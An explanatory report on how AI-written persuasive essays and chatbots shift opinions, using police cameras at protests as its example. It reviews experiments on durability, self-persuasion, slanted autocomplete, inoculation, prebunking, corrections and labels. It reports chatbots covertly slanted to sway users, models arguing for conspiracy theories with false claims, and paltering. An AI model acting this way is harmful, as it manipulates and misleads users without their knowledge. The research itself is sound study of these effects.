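The two rows on tuition, from the study by Chen and colleagues, are the most useful for predicting how long an essay's effect would last. The video was a fixed message, like an essay, and its effect faded no faster than that of the conversation. Shifts after newspaper opinion pieces have also lasted at least a month. A reasonable guess is therefore that about half of an essay's effect would remain after a month, although an essay full of statistics might be easier to forget than a teacher's story about students.

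In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues made a rare comparison between slanted and balanced answers. They asked 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and discussed its pros and cons with the rest. The favourable version left people 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than the balanced one, and the difference was 0.10 three weeks later. Assuming a standard deviation typical of policy questions, the initial difference is about 5 points out of 100. A user who asks a neutral question may therefore come away with a noticeably different opinion if the assistant answers one-sidedly. The result applies best to users who don't know their assistant has been slanted.

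Participants in these follow-ups did not have to read an opposing reply in the meantime. Among people who read one, less than half of an essay's effect may remain, since most opinions in Chong and Druckman's study reflected the more recent argument.

### Getting people to read it

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only the second. The team estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of attracting people's attention, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. But they judged traditional methods much easier to scale, because it is hard to get millions of people to talk politics with a chatbot.

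In the experiment on secret persuasion, Velez and colleagues showed how hard it can be to deliver a message in everyday conversations. They had expected nearly everyone whose chatbot argued about basic income to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the home page and suggested economic topics for people to discuss, and by the end 60% had encountered the subject. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked it partly because it fits into conversations about work and money.

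Limited exposure only partly explained the small effect. Among people whom the secret arguments reached, the estimated change was 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly 2 points out of 100, compared with about 12 points for the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had more than twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them, but they were no more persuaded than others.

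The secret arguments were short, with about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have worn off before the final survey. People who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous day showed a larger effect than those whose last opening was up to a week earlier. This comparison is only suggestive, because the participants chose when to talk about such subjects.

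Even this restrained approach annoyed some users. They were slightly more likely than others to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make the chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and more users would probably notice.

The camera essay avoids part of this problem because the requester brings up the subject and asks for a full argument. Such requests must be a small part of what assistants do. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 6% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. That category would also include requests for a neutral summary of the law.

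An essay shared outside the conversation can reach many more people, since one letter in a newspaper may have thousands of readers. But it competes for attention with everything else on the page. People who dislike politics will skip it, and people who follow politics closely will read it but may be harder to persuade.

### From 1,000 requests to a town's opinion

To see how these steps combine, suppose people in a town of 100,000 adults ask AI assistants for 1,000 essays in favour of police cameras at protests.

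| Step | Assumption | Result | Where the assumption comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes the essay | 80% of requests | 800 essays | The audit of eight models, which accepted 77% of requests for Facebook posts |
| The requester publishes it | 10% of essays | 80 published | A guess |
| People come across it | 200 per essay | 16,000 people | A guess |
| They read it through | 25% of them | 4,000 readers | A guess |
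| Their average support rises | 4 points | From 50 to 54 | Between the results for GPT-3 and those for newer models |
| Some of the rise remains after a month | Half | From 50 to 52 | The follow-ups on conversations and the video |

The figure of 4 points allows for newer models being more persuasive than GPT-3, and for newspaper readers being harder to persuade than paid participants. The example assumes that no one reads more than one of the essays or a reply from an opponent, and it leaves out the people who requested the essays.

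The average for the whole town is much smaller than the average for readers, because only 4% of adults have read an essay:

0.04 × 4 points = 0.16 points at first

0.04 × 2 points = 0.08 points after a month

An ordinary opinion poll could not detect either change. One can estimate how many people change sides by using the ratio from the open conversation about basic income, where an average rise of about 12 points went with a shift of 21 percentage points in the hypothetical vote. At the same ratio, a rise of 4 points would shift about 7% of readers, or 275 people, and about 140 of them would still be on the new side a month later. The true number could be very different, depending on the readers' initial views.

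The size of the effect on each reader is somewhat uncertain from the experiments. If the rise were 2 points instead of 4, all the results would halve, and if it were 7, they would nearly double. The results depend far more on the guesses about readership. If a national newspaper published one of the essays and 100,000 people read it to the end, it would have 25 times as many readers as all the essays in the example combined.

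## Effects on the person who asks for the essay

The calculation for the town did not include the people who requested the 1,000 essays. A requester chooses the side, can edit the text and may put their name to it, so the essay may affect them differently than it affects someone who reads it in a newspaper. In experiments, people who wrote arguments for a position, alone or with a slanted AI assistant, ended up about 5 to 12 points closer to it on a 100-point scale, but they did much of the writing themselves. Someone who lets an assistant write the whole essay probably does less to persuade themselves, though they may see more arguments that are new to them.

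### Arguing for something one opposes

Self-persuasion is a change of opinion that comes from thinking up the arguments oneself. Much of the evidence for it comes from research on a different idea, cognitive dissonance. In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel this discomfort when they act against their beliefs, and that they sometimes relieve it by changing the belief. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter of an open textbook, traces the evidence back to an experiment that Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Students did a boring task, and the experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next student that it was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 came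 to half believe what they had said.

Later researchers mostly used a design called induced compliance, in which they asked people to write an essay against their own view and varied how free the writers felt to refuse. Topics included higher tuition fees and a ban on campus speakers, which restricts rights. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. A 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this freedom (d = 2.40), but it had only ten people in each group.

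Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). At most of the laboratories, experimenters told students that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the increase, believing that a university committee would read them. The experimenters reminded one of these groups that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other subjects for the committee to look into.

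| What the students did | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, without the reminder | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other subjects | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions (d = −0.03). Writing the arguments did affect their opinions. Students who were free to refuse and argued for the policy ended up 0.46 points more favorable to it than those who wrote about something else, or about 6 points out of 100 (d = 0.26). They still strongly opposed the policy, at about 20 out of 100.

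Support also rose by 0.47 points in the third group. This may be because most students started near the bottom of the scale, or because the proposed increase seemed more reasonable once a committee was considering it. Without that group for comparison, the essay's effect would have looked twice as large as it was.

Vaidis and colleagues couldn't determine why the essay changed opinions. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But within the group that had the reminder, those who felt more conflicted were less favourable to the policy afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort caused the change. Perhaps the students who hated the policy most were both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade. Self-persuasion is a simpler explanation, since it requires only that the students found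 some of their own arguments convincing. Sleegers (2024) argued in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, that small samples are common throughout dissonance research and that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of induced compliance.

If self-persuasion is the right explanation, it matters little whether a teacher assigned the essay or the student volunteered, and much more whether the student thought up the arguments.

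### Writing with a slanted assistant

An assistant that suggests the next sentence leaves some of the thinking to the writer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large experiment on how such an assistant affects opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that it is good or that it is bad.

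The participants wrote 63% of the sentences in their posts without accepting any words suggested by GPT-3, and accepted only 11.5% of the sentences whole. Still, they were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue for the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, or about 5 to 7 points out of 100 on a typical policy question.

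Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published a larger test in 2026. It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. The death penalty and voting rights are among the topics in this research closest to civil liberties.

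People who used the slanted assistant moved nearly half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. The second experiment had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, and people who wrote without the assistant showed no such movement. About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

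Even the roughly 30% of users in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's side. Many of them presumably disagreed with the suggestions, so prior agreement does not easily explain their shift. Reading an argument and deciding whether to use it may be enough to change an opinion.

To study how AI suggestions influence writers, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 people, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out their own ideas. The writers then judged the suggestions and built on them instead of searching their memory for something to say. Subjects in the suggestions tended to appear in the essays, even when the researchers excluded text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control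 because they could always change the text.

### Warnings before and after

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in people's attitudes. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, is quoted as saying "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

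Warnings sometimes work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that conversations with ChatGPT were less persuasive when people were warned that it was biased towards the opposing party. That warning gave people a political reason to distrust the chatbot. A general warning that suggestions are biased doesn't tell a writer which ones to reject, and each may look sensible on its own.

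A person who requests a one-sided essay about police cameras already knows its slant, as does a reader who has been warned about it. Since the warnings failed, this knowledge probably won't protect the requester much either, although someone who chose the slant may read more critically than someone who was only told about it.

### A finished text to sign

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to requesting an essay, because the AI wrote a whole text. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each, drawn from a list of 100 that included some on civil liberties. For each proposal, participants gave a rating, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote its own version based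 on the participant's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the researchers asked the participant to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

People edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to the one they had written. When they did, just over half said it was because the AI's version better reflected their opinion. But other people who read both versions rated the writer's opinion 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in the AI's version, and rated the writer 7.8 points more confident.

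Most of the writers said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme. But when the researchers warned a new group that this tends to happen, the group edited the AI's paragraphs no more often and liked them just as much. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the problem either.

These experiments measured how the writers came across, so they can't show whether the writers' own opinions changed. They do show that people readily accept a stronger version of their opinion as their own. Someone who sends the camera essay to a newspaper and then has to defend it to the neighbours might gradually adopt the stronger version, but nobody in these studies had to do that.

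A smaller study seems to contradict this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on an AI were 68.9% more likely to produce an essay that took no side than people who wrote without AI, though the comparison involved only about 70 people. The results may be compatible if assistants hedge when they are given only a question but sharpen an opinion when the user supplies one, for example by asking for the case in favour of police cameras.

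### Arguing with an AI or writing alone

An assistant can also argue against the user, who then has to come up with the opposing arguments. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared such exchanges with writing an essay alone. Its 527 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, argued for or against their own view on subjects such as voting by mail. In the exchanges, GPT-5.1 asked the participant to argue one side and took the other.

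Participants who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the opposing view than those who defended their own in an essay (d = 0.43). Their preference for people on their own side over their opponents also fell more (d = 0.33), though this difference could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues calculated d from the variation that remained after statistical adjustment, so converting these figures to points in the usual way would overstate the effects.

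The AI was less useful to people who argued against their own view. Their opinions changed no more than those of people who wrote such an essay alone, and they reported less understanding of the other side during the task (d = 0.53). The AI argued well for what they really believed, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering. Their general tendency to consider other people's perspectives rose slightly over the next two weeks (d = 0.17), but this was an unplanned finding, and the comparison included only ten people who had written alone.

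The results most closely related to civil liberties are mixed. Support for democratic norms fell among people who defended their own view against the AI, compared with those who defended it in an essay (d = 0.35). Political intolerance differed little between the two groups. On both measures, many people started at the best possible score, so the survey could detect worsening more easily than improvement.

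Only 58 of the 527 participants wrote alone, and they were divided between the two sides, so every comparison with essay writers is rough. The more reliable result is that people changed their opinions more when the AI gave them opposing arguments than when they had to come up with those arguments themselves (d = 0.20). Someone who asks for a camera essay to test their own support for the cameras would probably learn more by asking the assistant to argue against the cameras.

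### Less thinking, more new arguments

Someone who asks an AI for a whole essay does even less of the thinking than the writers Bhat and colleagues studied. They type one sentence and get 800 words, without pauses during the writing to work out what they believe. If people persuade themselves by searching for reasons, most of that self-persuasion should disappear when the AI supplies the reasons. They can also treat the essay as the AI's work, which gives them less reason to infer their own opinion from it.

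The assistant probably knows more arguments than the requester. Someone writing alone for five minutes might say that cameras catch criminals and then get stuck, while the assistant can add arrest figures, the rules on deleting images and an answer to the objection about lawful protesters. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which arguments people came up with themselves lost some of their persuasive advantage as they became harder to think of. On a technical subject that the requester knows little about, the assistant's essay could therefore change their mind more than writing one themselves would.

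Williams-Ceci and colleagues provide the best evidence that active writing matters. In their first experiment, people who saw the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing changed their opinions less than people who got suggestions as they typed. Timing may also explain this difference, because the suggestions arrived just when the writer needed something to say. Both groups still had to write an essay, so the experiment can't show what happens to a person who writes nothing.

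An experiment could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to a side of the camera debate and then to different tasks.

| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Composing an essay from the assistant's notes, or reading a finished essay based on the same notes | The effect of composing |
| Composing an essay with the notes, or without them | The effect of new arguments |
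| Reading an essay one has requested, or the same essay without having requested it | The effect of making the request |
| Sending the essay under one's own name, or only reading it | The effect of signing it |

Researchers would need to measure people's opinions beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later, and include a comparison group that does an unrelated task. They should also record whether people read the essay, because someone who copies it straight into an email has neither thought up the arguments nor read them.

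### Supporters, students and the undecided

Most people who ask for an essay in favour of police cameras probably support them already, so their support has little room to grow. Still, writing in favour of one's own view may strengthen it, and Bai and colleagues found that AI texts worked better on readers who already leaned towards the policy. Supporters were also the least likely to notice a slant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The essay may mainly give them better arguments and a public position somewhat stronger than the one they started with.

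A student whose teacher assigns a side may have to defend the cameras despite opposing them, like the students who had to argue for higher fees. If the student writes the essay alone, a rise in support of about 6 points is a reasonable guess, whether or not the assignment is compulsory. Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions straight after the writing, so the rise may not last. A student who gets the essay from an assistant and hands it in unread should hardly change their opinion. One who has to defend it in class will read it closely and have to explain the arguments in their own words, which brings back some of the self-persuasion.

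An undecided person's opinion can shift the most in either direction, and they may choose which side to ask about almost at random. If they request only the case for the cameras, they will read the kind of one-sided argument that shifts ordinary readers' opinions by a few points, and they may remember it as their own research. Asking for equally strong essays on both sides and reading them together would largely prevent this, judging by the Patriot Act experiment, in which opposing arguments cancelled out when people read them at the same time.

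## Inoculation and opposing essays

Reading both sides together mostly cancels the effect of either, but few people who come across an essay in favour of police cameras at protests will read the other side at the same time. A second text could still prepare them to resist the essay before they read it, which psychologists call inoculation, or answer it afterwards. In experiments, inoculation has typically reduced the effect of a persuasive message by a few points out of 100. A later correction can remove the effect completely, but only among people who read it.

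### Beliefs that nobody attacks

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by studying cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear them questioned. One example was that people should brush their teeth often. McGuire expected such beliefs to be easy to overturn. Someone who has never heard an objection has not practiced answering one and sees no need to, much as a person raised without germs has no resistance to disease.

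A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. McGuire's equivalent was a text that mentioned some arguments against the truism and then refuted them. He expected the objections to alert readers that someone could attack their belief, and the refutations to help them defend it. He thought people would pay little attention to a text that instead gave them more reasons to believe the truism, because they had never doubted it.

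McGuire and Papageorgis tested inoculation in an experiment published in 1961. Students who had read objections to their beliefs, along with refutations, changed those beliefs less after a strong attack than students who had read supportive arguments or nothing. The paper left out so many statistics that the size of the effect was unclear.

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. The truisms were that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is very important. One group read essays of 700 to 800 words that raised objections and refuted them, a second read equally long essays with only supportive arguments, and a third read nothing. The students then rated their belief in each truism from 1 to 15. Two to seven days later, they all read an attack on each truism, about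 as long as the camera essay, and rated their beliefs again.

| What they read first | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supportive arguments | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Students who had read supportive arguments started with the strongest beliefs, but the attack weakened their beliefs at least as much as those of students who had read nothing. Inoculated students' beliefs fell 37% less than those of students who had read nothing, but they had started slightly lower, perhaps because even a refuted objection can leave some doubt. After the attack, their beliefs were only 0.60 points stronger, or about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Inoculation worked less well for antibiotics, where the fall was not detectably smaller than with no text.

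John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled decades of these experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. Fransen and colleagues report that it found inoculated people resisted attacks better than people who had read nothing (d of about 0.43) or had read supportive arguments (d of about 0.22). If opinions on a divisive policy had a standard deviation of 27 points, these differences would be about 12 and 6 points. In the Dutch experiment, a d of about 0.4 corresponded to only 6 points because the students' answers varied much less.

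Many of the later experiments measured beliefs only before the inoculation and after the attack, or only after the attack. In those experiments, inoculated people could have ended up with stronger beliefs because the inoculation persuaded them directly, rather than helping them resist the attack. This problem is greater for a disputed policy than for a truism, since a text can persuade people more when they don't already agree.

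### How far civil liberties resemble truisms

At least 95% of voters in the 1960 survey agreed with general statements about democracy, so these looked like truisms. Most people rarely have to explain why a group they hate should be allowed to speak. The party activists in McClosky's survey were more consistent, which fits McGuire's idea that defending a belief takes practice.

But the camera essay doesn't have to attack the right to protest, so a reader could defend that right and still accept the essay's conclusion. Readers may have less practice defending the belief that some people will stay away from a lawful protest if the police can identify them. An inoculating text would need to defend that belief, since almost everyone already accepts the right to protest.

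Many readers support the cameras or are undecided, so they also have no belief for the text to protect. Fransen and colleagues invited only students who rated both truisms at 10 or higher to read the attack, and excluded 188 who did not. Truisms can also become controversial over time. In a pilot test with 56 students, none of McGuire's original truisms reached the required average of 13. Their averages ranged from 6.25 to 11.73.

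Some researchers use "therapeutic" inoculation for people who already hold the belief that the text refutes. This can be useful when the belief is false, but for supporters of police cameras it would simply be an attempt to change their minds.

### An inoculating text for the camera essay

An inoculating text has two parts: a threat, which tells readers that someone may challenge their view, and a refutation of the arguments they are likely to meet. For a reader who opposes the cameras, it could look like this:

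> Essays in favour of police cameras can be convincing, even to people who care about the right to protest. You may read that facial recognition led to 962 arrests in London in a year, but those arrests were not a test of cameras at protests. You may also read that the system immediately deletes images of peaceful marchers, but it does so only when it finds no match, and it can match the wrong person.

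This paragraph is a short argument against the cameras. It would probably lower support a little among people who never read the essay, so an organisation that wanted to stay neutral would also have to prepare readers for essays against the cameras. Supporters can use the same method, since an essay for the cameras that raises and rebuts objections may also prepare its readers for a critic's reply.

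The reader would have to see the inoculating text before the essay, and an assistant can arrange this only for the requester. It usually doesn't know who else will read the essay, and a requester who wants to win people over is unlikely to publish a warning first. A school, a newspaper or a civil-liberties group could reach other readers first, but it would have to predict the essay's main arguments. That is easier for facial recognition, where the same few arguments keep coming up, than for an emergency power the government announced yesterday.

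### AI-written prebunking

Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. AI can write these refutations quickly, which helps when rumours spread faster than experts can respond. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested AI-written prebunking on 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 American election (*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, 2024). Some read an AI-written article refuting one of five election rumours, while others read one about returning to the office. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour.

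Belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had read about offices, and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the refutation. The refutation therefore made a difference of about 0.5 points, and a smaller difference remained a week later. Refutations that people had helped to refine worked no better than ones produced entirely by AI.

In a second experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) assigned about 90% of their 5,432 participants to a conversation with GPT-4o and the rest to an article. In both formats, some participants got refutations of election rumours, while a comparison group got material on other voting topics. Belief in the rumours was 0.32 points lower than in the comparison group at first and 0.20 points lower in a follow-up after the election. Belief in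 rumours that the refutations had not covered fell by 0.48 points, more than belief in the covered ones, possibly because participants had just read articles promoting only the covered rumours. Trust in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but the researchers could no longer detect this gain after the election.

Everyone in these two experiments read the rumours, so the results can't show whether the inoculation helped people resist them or persuaded people directly. A study led by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan could distinguish the two because it varied both the inoculation and the misinformation. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues taught half of 3,007 Americans how the tobacco industry had used fake experts, and warned them that others were using the same tactic on climate change and genetically modified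 food. Each participant later read a misleading article about one of those subjects.

The inoculation improved people's choice of news. When choosing among four climate headlines, 73% of inoculated people picked one with reliable experts, compared with 64% of the others. The inoculation mostly made people warier of unreliable headlines and did not make them keener on reliable ones. It also made them slightly less likely to click on a headline about 90 Nobel laureates who consider genetically modified food safe, possibly because the headline looked like the tactic they had just learned about.

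The misleading articles still made inoculated people's beliefs less accurate. The loss of accuracy was about 40% smaller than among people who weren't inoculated, but that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that inoculation gives partial protection. A German replication of the study on which the researchers based their design found almost no benefit from inoculation.

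A chatbot can get people to work out a refutation themselves instead of giving them one. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a chatbot that stated misconceptions about subjects such as binge drinking and got users to argue against them. Each of the 61 participants used the chatbot for one subject, wrote refutations alone for another, read a supportive essay on a third and got no preparation for the fourth. After participants read a misleading essay, their certainty about the truth fell by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale for the subject they had discussed with the chatbot, and by 2.18 points for the subject with no preparation.

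That result is less convincing than it looks because some topics were much easier to defend than others. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between topics and between people, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation was 0.32 points, which could easily be chance. Participants read the misleading essay right after the conversation, so the experiment did not test whether the protection lasts.

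### How fast protection fades

In the second election experiment, about 60% of the effect on the targeted rumours remained after a week or more. Longer-lasting effects usually appear on measures other than opinion. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports a 2025 Instagram campaign that showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. In a quiz afterwards, 60% of the users who had watched at least half of the video recognised fearmongering in an invented headline, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

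The quiz asked people to name a tactic, but not what they believed. Only about 1% of users answered it, and the groups were not properly randomised, so people already interested in manipulation may have answered more often. The follow-up probably reached different people from the same groups. Still, the campaign suggests that people can remember a very short message for months.

The researchers on that campaign cite work by Maertens and colleagues, who found that memory is one of the best predictors of how quickly inoculation wears off. Short inoculations against a single tactic lasted longer than complicated ones against several. Teaching readers of the camera essay one point well, such as that arrest figures don't measure the effect of cameras at protests, may therefore work better than rebutting every argument. But that point may not help them with an essay that leaves out the arrest figures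 and makes a different case.

### When the essay is accurate

Almost all of these tests concerned false or misleading claims. When a rumour is false, successful inoculation leaves people with more accurate beliefs, and researchers can measure the improvement. The camera essay, however, may contain no false claims. An inoculated reader who still opposes the cameras has resisted persuasion, but may not be better informed than a reader the essay persuaded.

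Part of the dispute is also about values. Evidence can show how often the software matches the wrong person, but not how many false matches are acceptable in exchange for an arrest. An inoculating text can remind readers what they would give up, but a supporter who has considered this and still prefers the cameras hasn't made a mistake that the text could correct.

Inoculation against a tactic might carry over better than inoculation against particular claims. Readers could learn to ask what a one-sided essay has left out, which would help them with essays for and against the cameras without favouring either side. But the experiments above taught people to spot fake experts and fearmongering, which are easier to recognise than a missing fact. Nyhan's study also suggests that readers could become suspicious of good arguments along with bad ones.

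### Two essays or a debate

An assistant could avoid having to predict the other side's arguments by offering a second essay, against the cameras, to everyone who asks for one in favour of them. Most assistants would probably write it, as they did when asked for arguments in the audit of Facebook posts. Someone preparing for a debate would probably welcome the second essay, but someone writing to a newspaper could ignore it without the newspaper's readers ever knowing it existed.

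The second essay also has to be good, since the arguments that cancelled each other out in the Patriot Act experiment were about equally strong. A weak essay against the cameras might make supporters more confident, because they could easily refute it themselves. Inoculation theory predicts this, although McGuire's texts gave readers the refutation.

A debate between two AIs would add replies, so each side would have to answer the other's best points. This should make it harder to hide a false match rate or exaggerate what the arrest figures prove. But many people who would read one essay won't read a longer debate. If different models argued the two sides, the more persuasive model could win with the weaker case. Using the same model for both would reduce this problem, though it might still argue one side better.

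The closest experiment here is in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), where GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that the participants believed. Belief fell by 11.9 points out of 100 when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate and by 10.9 in the ordinary version, a difference well within chance. Calling an exchange a debate apparently doesn't make people much more defensive, but these participants heard only one AI, and it always argued against them.

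### Corrections afterwards

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested corrections after an AI had misled people. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The study, first released in January 2026, now covers four experiments with 3,996 people. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it. A version without safeguards had similar effects, raising belief by 13.6 points and lowering it by 12.1.

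The researchers then told the people who had heard the case for the theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation refuted the AI's false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points among those who had talked to the standard version and by 19.2 points among the others. This left belief in the two groups about 3 and 6 points lower, respectively, than at the start.

Such a complete reversal is less likely after a camera essay. In the experiments, participants received the correction immediately and learned that the AI had deceived them, which gave them a reason to distrust everything it had said. There was also a lot to correct, because 23% of the standard model's relevant factual claims for the conspiracy theories were clearly false. A fact-checker would find much less to correct in an accurate essay. The experiments also had no group that gave a second rating without a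 correction, so some of the fall could have happened without one.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case for the conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. This was partly because the model didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. The researchers suggest that it was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

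Most of these conspiracy theories were false, so a model instructed to be accurate couldn't use some of its most persuasive material. The case for police cameras doesn't depend on invented evidence, so the same instruction would probably weaken it less. But an essay can still mislead by citing a true arrest figure without context. To correct this, a second text has to supply the context, and one that does so for each main argument is close to an opposing essay.

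A correction can work as a single message. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues found that one message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a debunking conversation. The message lowered belief by about 10 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. It did need facts, since a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered belief by only 3.8 points in the first experiment.

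GPT-5.2 wrote each of these messages in response to the reasons the participant had just given, and a general text may have less effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that, in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events more than an unrelated chat or a fixed fact sheet did. These studies suggest that a reply works best when it addresses a reader's own reasons, though they covered different theories. An assistant can do this for the person who requested the essay, while someone who answers a letter in a newspaper has to guess why its readers found it convincing.

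People persuaded by an argument also don't necessarily repeat it. In the fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to one of four newer models. Arguments for a conspiracy theory raised the share willing to post in its favour by at most 9 percentage points, while arguments against it raised the share willing to post against it by 22 points. People may worry that sharing a conspiracy theory will make them look foolish. Supporting police cameras carries less of that risk, so readers persuaded by the camera essay may be more willing to repeat its arguments.

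How well a correction works for downstream readers depends largely on whether it reaches the same people as the essay. Suppose 100 people read a letter in favour of the cameras and their support rises by 4 points on average. If 30 of them then read a reply that completely removes the effect, the average rise across all 100 is still 2.8 points.

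## Labels, warnings and caveats

A note printed with the camera essay reaches readers as they read, whereas a later reply may miss them. The note's effect depends heavily on its wording. Labelling a text as AI-written has had almost no effect on how much it changes readers' opinions about policy. Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, or that it may be biased, has usually cut its persuasive effect by a quarter to a half. No published experiment appears to have tested a caveat about an objection that a persuasive essay leaves out.

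### Four notes for the same essay

| Note | Possible wording for the camera essay |
|---|---|
| AI label | "An AI system wrote this essay." |
| Intent disclosure | "The aim of this essay is to persuade you to support police cameras at protests." |
| Bias warning | "The AI that wrote this essay is biased in favour of the police." |
| Caveat | "This essay omits the objection that cameras may scare people away from lawful protests." |

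These disclaimers give the reader different information. The AI label doesn't reveal the essay's purpose, since an AI could also have written a neutral briefing. The intent disclosure reveals the purpose but doesn't imply that anything in the essay is wrong. The bias warning, which may be unfair, gives a reason to distrust the author. Only the caveat is about the cameras themselves.

### "Written by AI"

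*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of the AI label on fixed texts. In it, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written case for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the text was or whether they would share it.

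This wasn't because readers ignored the label, since about 95% of those who saw it believed it. The label also told many of them something new, since only 31% of the readers who saw no label thought AI had written the text, while 39% thought a person had.

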